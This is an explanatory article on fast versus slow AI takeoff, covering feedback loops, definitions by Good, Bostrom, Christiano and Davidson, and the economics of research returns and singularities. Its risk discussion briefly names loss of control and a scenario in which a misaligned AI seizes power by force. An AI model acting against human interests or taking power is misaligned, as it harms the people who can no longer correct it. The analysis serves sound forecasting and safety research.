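# Fast and slow AI takeoff: feedback loops, trajectories, risks and who expects which

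## What an AI takeoff is, and what makes one fast or slow

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and begins to transform technology and the economy. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and what would drive it. Benjamin Todd sorts them into two camps in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a close interest in AI.

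| | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main feedback loop | Algorithms; chips, robots and productivity take over later | Chips and robotic workers; algorithms add very little |
| Trajectory | Steady progress, an intelligence explosion of 3 to 12 months, then an industrial explosion that gathers speed | Intelligence, technology and industry all accelerate gradually over 5 to 20 years |
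| Example scenario | *AI 2027* | Epoch AI's GATE model |
| Main risks | Sudden loss of control, or concentration of power | Gradual disempowerment |
| Typical background of proponents | Mathematics, philosophy, physics, computer science | Economics |

In the left-hand column, AI becomes good at coding and AI research while daily life changes little. About ten million digital researchers, running in a data centre, improve the algorithms they run on. Less than a year later there are about 300 million, each more capable than a person, and they start working on chips, robots and the rest of the economy only then. *AI 2027* is a narrative forecast of this kind. In the right-hand column, the algorithms never improve fast enough to sustain this process, so progress has to wait for revenue, factories and machines. GATE, a macroeconomic model, traces how revenue from AI could pay for more and more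 hardware.

Fast and slow takeoffs carry different risks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests in ways people can no longer correct. Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

Todd thinks an algorithmic feedback loop is more likely than not, though he is unsure how far it would go. He cites no survey for the row on professional backgrounds. Still, his sorting gives the two terms a usable meaning. Used without qualification, "fast takeoff" means a takeoff driven first by algorithmic progress, with an explosion in capabilities lasting months to about a year. "Slow takeoff" means one driven mainly by chips and robots, accelerating over about 5 to 20 years.

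### Loops, elasticities and kinds of growth

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It needs people and compute, which means computing hardware or the amount of calculation that the hardware performs. Compute is used to train and run models and to test research ideas. Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

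Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory quadruples its chips in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, it ends the year with twelve times the effective compute.

A feedback loop exists when the output of a system today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. Takeoff arguments turn on four of them:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, which yield better AI on the same chips, which improves algorithms again.
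- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI.
- In the chip production loop, AI, its revenue and eventually robots produce more chips, which run more AI.
- In the robot loop, robots produce goods and more robots, so the workforce grows along with output.

Each loop has a generation time, which is how long one trip around it takes. The software loop is in the fast column largely because a new algorithm can run on existing chips, whereas making more chips requires factories. Any loop can also hit a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole loop no matter how much the others grow.

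How strongly a loop feeds back depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. If output is the square root of an input, for example, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input raises output by only 41%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of all the links in a loop, so one weak link can make the loop's feedback weak even if the other links are strong.

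The last distinction is between exponential growth and growth that is faster than exponential. Something that doubles every 12 months grows exponentially, and after five years it is 32 times as large. If the first doubling takes 12 months but each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before (12 months, then 9, then 6.75), growth is faster than exponential, and it reaches 32 times the starting size in just over three years. The intervals add up to 48 months, so mathematically there would be infinitely many doublings within four years, though real quantities run into limits well before that.

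Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the strict mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most writers, including Todd, use it more loosely to mean that AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The looser sense is more useful here. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which production grows rapidly once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and power plants.

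People use the term "recursive self-improvement" so differently that it has become nearly unusable. In a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the same paper's authors report that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or faster-than-exponential growth. They prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or new chips.

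### From Good's argument to Christiano's definition

The idea that machines might improve machines is about as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine might help to make up its own programs. His wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, based an argument on a similar idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

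Good's premises establish that a loop exists, but not that it is strong enough for an explosion. For example, the first such machine might design a successor that is 10% better, the successor might improve on itself by only 5%, and the gain might halve again at every step. Each machine would design a better one, as Good requires, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the general objection that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop meets a bottleneck. Yudkowsky, who opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, also treated the question as one of growth rates, specifically the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence.

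Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then argued the point at length with the economist Robin Hanson, in what came to be called the "foom" debate. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a compilation of rival usages, outlines their positions. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which a single system, probably by improving itself, quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He later suggested that self-improvement was not strictly necessary for this. Hanson replied that AI capabilities were unlikely to grow so unevenly between projects that one project, or a handful, would outrun all the others.

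Hanson argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, so it is misleading to say he expected a slow takeoff, as later readers often do. He had in mind emulations, software copies of human brains that would work for a living. The two men disagreed about whether the growth would happen in one place or across a whole economy.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put clock time at the centre instead. Bostrom measured takeoff from the moment a system is roughly at human level to the moment it is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries on this scheme, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, also gives the equation behind it:

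rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI supplies the effort, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. Whether the rate of improvement also rises depends on how recalcitrance changes, which Good's argument also leaves open.

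Bostrom's classes don't match today's camps well. His "moderate" class includes both an explosion of 3 to 12 months and much of the range from 5 to 20 years. The meaning of "fast" has changed since 2014. 80,000 Hours reports that few people still think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, and likewise if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth averages about 19% a year, while a one-year doubling means 100%. He reasoned that somebody will build a cruder version of any very powerful AI first, and that the cruder version will already change a great deal.

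Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turned the definition into a ratio of successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast, which is Christiano's four-to-one threshold, and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano guessed in 2017 that the ratio would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by ratios slightly under 2, and gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

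In the estimates of past world output that Davidson used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and all five doublings since then had ratios below 2. The industrial revolution was therefore not a fast takeoff by this measure. Kokotajlo, who looked for precedents for the research group AI Impacts, found a plausible one in the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when it seems unlikely that output had doubled over a span of 24,000 years, though records for that period are sparse. The years after 1300 nearly qualify, because output doubled within 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200. But output had doubled in an earlier 1,200-year period, so the case technically fails.

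### Duration, continuity and driver

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes this distinction and also separates speed from continuity. A takeoff is discontinuous if capabilities jump. The size of a jump is usually measured by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement, a measure due to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. People often conflate three properties when they call a takeoff "fast": a short duration, a sudden jump in capabilities, and being driven by software.

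A takeoff can be short without any jump. A commenter on the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines that simply training larger models works all the way to superintelligence, which requires 10^34 calculations, and that the first AI able to transform the economy requires 3 × 10^33, a little under a third as many. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, the two systems would arrive less than a year apart. This short takeoff would be smooth and driven entirely by extra hardware, and it would also be a long way off if both numbers are far beyond present budgets.

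A takeoff can also contain a large discontinuity and still be long. A single discovery might bring ten years' worth of AI progress in one week, with no comparable discovery for decades afterward. Software progress doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. Algorithms have improved severalfold a year for some time, mostly through the work of human researchers, and nobody calls those years a takeoff.

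This is why the essay objects to calling Christiano's scenario "slow". It argues that a smooth takeoff may well reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one, because AI helps to build AI throughout and not only at the end. One commenter recalls that Christiano compared slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would mean 18 months if that revolution lasted 150 years. Another thinks Christiano probably expected more like 5 to 10 years, which is also hardly slow in the everyday sense.

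Authors disagree about how takeoff speed relates to timelines, mainly because they hold different things fixed. Davidson holds fixed how much compute it takes to train human-level AI. On that assumption, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that, in practice, someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably expect longer timelines too. Both can be right, because without Davidson's assumption, whatever makes AI hard to improve after it reaches human level may also have made that level hard to reach.

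The driver is the hardest of the three properties to observe. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI R&D with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. In this model, a system can pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration, and progress can be rapid with the number below 1 if something else is driving it. The speed of capability gains is therefore weak evidence for or against a software loop.

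### Three hard cases for the definitions

Christiano's test measures output, so a gradual rise in AI can look sudden by that test. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI produces 0.06, and total output is the sum of the two. AI's output grows at a constant rate, fivefold every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 100.06 | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100.3 | 0.2% |
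| 2 | 1.5 | 101.5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 107.5 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 137.5 | 28% |
| 5 | 187.5 | 287.5 | 109% |

The total grows by only 37% over four years and then more than doubles in the fifth, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If AI's output grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the takeoff would be slow. If it tripled each year, the takeoff would be almost exactly on the line between fast and slow. The result also depends on the assumption that the amounts simply add. If AI also makes people more productive, it contributes more in the early years, so the total starts to climb sooner and the takeoff looks slower.

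Davidson deals with this by separating the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. Either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep capable AI out of the economy at first and ease only over decades, so that a fast takeoff in capabilities leads to a slow one in impact. In Davidson's extreme version, rules keep AI from having much economic effect at all until a misaligned system takes power by force. Alternatively, firms might adopt advanced systems more quickly than earlier ones, so that impact rises faster than capabilities.

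He measures impact by the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth of 5% is clearly above the recent rate of about 3%, and at 20% he expects people to struggle to keep up. For capabilities, he mainly uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would pay for itself and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.

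Davidson emphasises the capability measures for two reasons. Economic signs may show up only after dangerous capabilities exist. Physical limits can also hide a great deal of cognitive progress. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. He concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure most of his capability quantities today.

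A second difficulty arises if only AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI might become superb at optimising code and training runs, where a computer can easily check the result, but remain mediocre at work that has little good training data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while economic output grew no faster than before.

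Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them, and on how that share changes. If a 10% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by 5% at first but by only 1% a few years later, broad capabilities can accelerate much less than algorithmic efficiency does. Christiano's test would then register nothing, even though AI companies would be experiencing something very like the first stage of a fast takeoff. Separating algorithmic progress from broad capabilities is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematics and software in general are also easy to check, and progress there would have economic effects of its own. A narrow system might also discover a more general learning method, which would make the acceleration broad.

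Cotra proposes a measure that doesn't rely on output or on the vague terms "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence". The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced physical technology over the last 20 years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at that pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work in them.

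On the classic fast view, AI at first barely speeds up physical technology, because everything is happening in software. Months later, vastly superhuman AI produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI still improves AI at a faster-than-exponential rate, but only once machines have taken over physical work too, including making chips. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, and some of that speedup comes before AI can fully automate science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

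The speed of a takeoff matters because it affects how large a technological lead a country gets from being slightly ahead in AI. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the research institute Forethought of a century of technological progress in under ten years, or more than ten years of progress per calendar year. At ten years of progress per year, a country that leads by six months in AI leads by five years in technology. If two centuries of progress fit into six months, the same lead amounts to two hundred years, and Cotra points out that a lead of centuries in weapons would probably let a country impose its will on all others. There are no statistics on "years of progress", and combining fields as different as batteries and spacecraft into one average takes a good deal of judgement, so the measure is more useful for clarifying what people disagree about than for settling who is right.

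### The view that there will be no takeoff

Both camps in Todd's table expect a transformation, but many other people expect none. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the more extreme risks from AI hold this third view. They think automated science will speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down. Many of them expect AGI soon, but think it will sustain economic growth of about 2% for a while longer, or perhaps add half a percentage point.

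Todd describes two routes to such an outcome. In the first, capabilities may level off because more compute stops improving them or because revenue no longer pays for it. In the second, AI may become extremely good at mathematics and coding but leave so much other work undone that the economy carries on as before. He compares the second case to electric light, which changed a great deal but did not start a self-sustaining loop in which people bought ever more lamps.

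*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that people who expect no takeoff may still expect superintelligent computers at some point, because "no takeoff" is a claim about growth. The compilation named the philosopher William MacAskill as a prominent sceptic. He has since co-written *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the source of Forethought's estimate of a century of progress in under a decade.

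The boundary between a slow takeoff and no takeoff is unclear. Christiano's definition compares a four-year doubling with the first one-year doubling, so it does not apply if the one-year doubling never comes. The compilation suggests that the no-takeoff view rules out annual growth above roughly 30%. By that threshold, an economy growing at a steady 20% a year would not have taken off, even though it would double in less than four years and reach the upper mark of Davidson's measure of impact.

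## The software loop: AI that improves its own algorithms

The case for a fast takeoff depends on the software loop, which can turn without new chips, factories or robots. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider future AI systems that can handle the whole development cycle on their own, from formulating research questions to testing the finished system. They conclude that such systems could speed up AI progress significantly, even though ideas become harder to find. The argument has four premises:

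1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. Existing chips can run a very large number of copies.
3. The copies' work makes the next AI better, or cheaper to run.
4. The improvement outpaces diminishing returns, so each round of research speeds up the next.

Good's argument of 1966 left out diminishing returns, and most recent work on the loop is about how strong they are.

The evidence that AI can do the research comes mainly from the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI did 1% of its R&D work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from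 the company's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and his co-authors, who include staff of both companies, tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can match the improvements that human researchers make, at the same cost. Research could meet this definition while companies still employ people to do it, because of regulation or slow adoption.

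Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run about 20 million copies of an AI researcher. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and dividing by that number gives 20 million if such a run counts as one researcher's working day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of roughly ten times either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people now working on frontier AI research at under 10,000.

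The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present systems, and that the company would use all these chips for research. It also measures how much text a model writes, whether or not the model solves the task. But even the low end of the range is about 200 times the human workforce.

The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Part of the fall comes from better hardware. At the slowest rate, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as much AI work after about two years, and at the fastest, after about eight months. By comparison, the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

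The remaining issue is diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, each doubling of the AI workforce is enough to produce the next one.

### The condition for acceleration

The exact condition comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in this form:

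dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52% faster rather than 100% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4, every doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by 24% if the number of researchers stays the same.

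With a constant research workforce, growth in Jones's model slows down. He explained the steady growth of technology by a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. AI can take over that role. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs it, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

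and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, A is the only quantity on the right that changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

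The numbers above satisfy the condition, since r is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which makes progress 52% faster. But new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the new pace by 24% and leaves a net gain of 15%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, the cut is 43%, and each doubling leaves progress 13% slower than before.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1+λ−β, which is better called the exponent on A. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. In the example with β = 0.4, r as used here is 1.5 and the exponent on A is 1.2.

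When r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls. Suppose efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. After ten years, the growth rate has dropped to less than a third of its starting value, but efficiency is more than 300 times as high. If it had kept tripling every year, it would be 59,000 times as high.

Replacing labour with C × A is exact only if A measures how efficiently a model uses compute when it runs. A 10% cut in the compute needed to run a model then allows about 10% more copies. If A instead measures how efficiently a company can train a model of a given ability, growth in A produces smarter researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, but concede that this may be questionable. The assumption could understate the growth,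 because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord calls the usual model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The condition r > 1 also assumes full automation. For the period before then, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other factors, and the product must exceed 1. The first is how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and the second is how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1.5, these two must multiply to more than 0.67. On present data, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop falls short, though it appears to be strengthening.

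### How quickly progress would accelerate

The same equation shows how long an acceleration would take. Let g be the growth rate of efficiency at the start. If efficiency is tripling every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. As the loop runs, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line, by λ−β each year. It begins at 1/g, and progress is ten times as fast when it reaches a tenth of that. So the wait is

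years until progress is ten times as fast = 0.9 / ((λ−β) g)

The formula contains the difference between λ and β, not their ratio, so two loops with the same r can accelerate at different speeds.

| λ | β | r | Yearly gain in efficiency at the start | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Total gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3-fold | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
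| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3-fold | 2.7 years | 2,200-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 370-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 6.3-fold | 1.2 years | 370-fold |

The last column matters because algorithms cannot improve indefinitely. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, efficiency must rise 100,000-fold before progress becomes ten times as fast, and algorithms may reach their limit first. As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually drop below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

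Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as it is now about 1.5 years after full automation. Their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The resulting r of 1.39 is lower than the 1.5 in the first two rows, but the acceleration comes sooner because λ and β are further apart and because efficiency is assumed to grow faster at the start, doubling every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. If efficiency initially grew threefold a year, reaching the tenfold speed would take 2.1 years with the same λ and β.

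The remaining difference, between the table's 1.2 years and their 1.5, comes from the method. They add up separate doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings. They count nine, which take 17 months, and round that up to 1.5 years. The continuous formula gives 15 months because it doesn't round to whole doublings and the pace already rises during the first one.

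A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord, following Jones, gives 1 as the upper limit, since researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is about 0.72, and the wait in the continuous formula lengthens from 15 months to 21.

"Ten times as fast" describes the pace at the end of the period, not the average over it. Nine doublings at the starting pace would have taken 40.5 months, so the calculation by Chan and colleagues compresses a little over three years of software progress into 17 months. This assumes that r holds steady and that no other bottleneck appears.

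### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. In that case, growth in research effort must have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. This means r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency doubles every 18, then r is 24/18, or about 1.33, meaning that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times for each doubling of research effort.

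Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2). Only one of the three lies entirely above 1, so in the other two fields the data are compatible with a loop that dies out.

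Counting authors misses researchers in neighboring fields whose ideas also drove progress if the field is defined too narrowly, and includes people who contributed nothing if it is defined too broadly. Either error affects the estimate of r if the people wrongly left out or included have grown in number at a different rate from the rest.

Growth in compute is a more serious problem. The number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and some algorithmic advances help mainly on large computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce. If progress that depended on more chips is attributed to researchers, the estimates of r are too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed number of chips.

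Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting compute as a research input along with people. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1. The r of the fully automated loop is different because only labour grows there. If labour accounts for half of the effect of research effort and chips for the other half, then with chips fixed, a ratio of 1 becomes 0.5, and progress slows down. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to study how far labour can make up for missing compute.

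The ratio also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 2.5-fold a year for progress in pretraining frontier models (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) and tenfold a year for progress in everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples every year, the ratio is 0.8 with the lower estimate and 2.1 with the higher one, and counting researchers more accurately would not remove that uncertainty.

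Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out the software tools around the model and post-training, the later stages in which developers adapt a model to particular kinds of work. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, although the number of AI researchers that fit on the chips depends on how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues don't know whether the returns are similar for training and running models.

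Even perfect data from a period of steady growth would not be enough to predict an explosion's speed, because they could be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not the two values separately. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 could have the same history as one with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, but after automation the second would reach a tenfold acceleration more than a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute. The answers would bear directly on λ, though they would be opinions. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments, and this evidence supports them.

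Despite the uncertainty, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They use a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their model can mix human and AI labour, with the AI share growing as AI becomes more efficient. 80,000 Hours considers it the most complete model of both the strength of the loop and how soon other constraints slow it to a stop. It reports that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in a single year, and that as many as ten years' worth was possible.

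80,000 Hours also shows how much the digital workforce would grow if three years of algorithmic progress happened in one. In each of the past five years, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of models that a given set of chips can run. Three years of tripling would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million, close to the figure of about 300 million in Todd's fast scenario.

The range from 0.4 to 3.6 spans outcomes from a clear slowdown to very rapid acceleration. A central estimate slightly above 1 makes self-sustaining acceleration somewhat more likely than not, provided AI does all of the research and compute isn't a bottleneck. The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan's paper, and Whitfill worked with Ho, with Wu and with Cunningham.

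### Why a singularity is unlikely even if progress explodes

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and efficiency tripling at the start, progress is ten times as fast after 4.1 years and infinitely fast after about 4.6. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, a line it never crosses. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and most people who use such models think the equation will stop fitting before then. Ord asks instead whether the loop itself would head towards a singularity or only seems to because of the form of the equation.

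Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose AI researchers learn from each other, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their total number. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A log(A), and efficiency grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. In the Jones equation, by contrast, any exponent on A above 1 leads to an asymptote. Ord considers the A log(A) case plausible but narrow, since even a little duplicated work could remove it.

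His stronger objection is that the Jones equation is continuous, so any rise in efficiency immediately adds researchers working on the next improvement. In practice the loop has a generation time, because somebody has to design a change, test it, train a model and put it to work. Ord compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume climbs in steps. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI research they can last months or years.

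If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, no singularity is possible, however large the improvements are. By any given date the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each run has added a finite amount. For example, suppose that a generation takes three months and that successive gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, each the square of the one before. After a year, efficiency has risen 32,768-fold. This growth is far faster than exponential, but efficiency remains finite at every date.

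Ord proves that such a loop produces a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both. He supposed that AIs do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

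Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also approach zero, but their sum has no limit. With these times, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if each generation adds only 1/n to A. How quickly the generation times shrink therefore matters far more than the size of each improvement.

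Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. A loop of fixed length that delivers ever larger gains has a doubling time that shrinks to zero, but it still cannot produce a singularity. A rising growth rate isn't a sign of a singularity either. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the result would still be finite on every date.

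Real generation times vary widely. AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Eth and Davidson explored a loop in which AI directly reduces the generation time by shortening its own training, but they don't claim that it could do so indefinitely. For these reasons, Ord thinks that very fast growth without a singularity is the default.

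In his outline of how such an explosion might unfold, growth is exponential at first, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, if each generation still improves A by a fixed percentage. Finally, efficiency levels off as it approaches its limit. Models like the Jones equation could describe the period of falling generation times well but fail afterwards.

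This limits what an estimate of r can establish. A value above 1 describes returns over the range of efficiency that the data cover, but a singularity depends on the entire path, including levels of efficiency that no system has reached. Ord treats a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends also looking at how quickly and how far companies can cut their generation times. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and for post-training in which a computer checks the model's answers.

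The choice of what A measures also matters. Chess strength is usually stated in Elo points, and by that measure chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale, although switching to a logarithm never creates or removes a singularity. Some measures can also become infinite without any paradox. For example, a system that makes no errors on a narrow set of tasks has an infinite average time between errors on those tasks.

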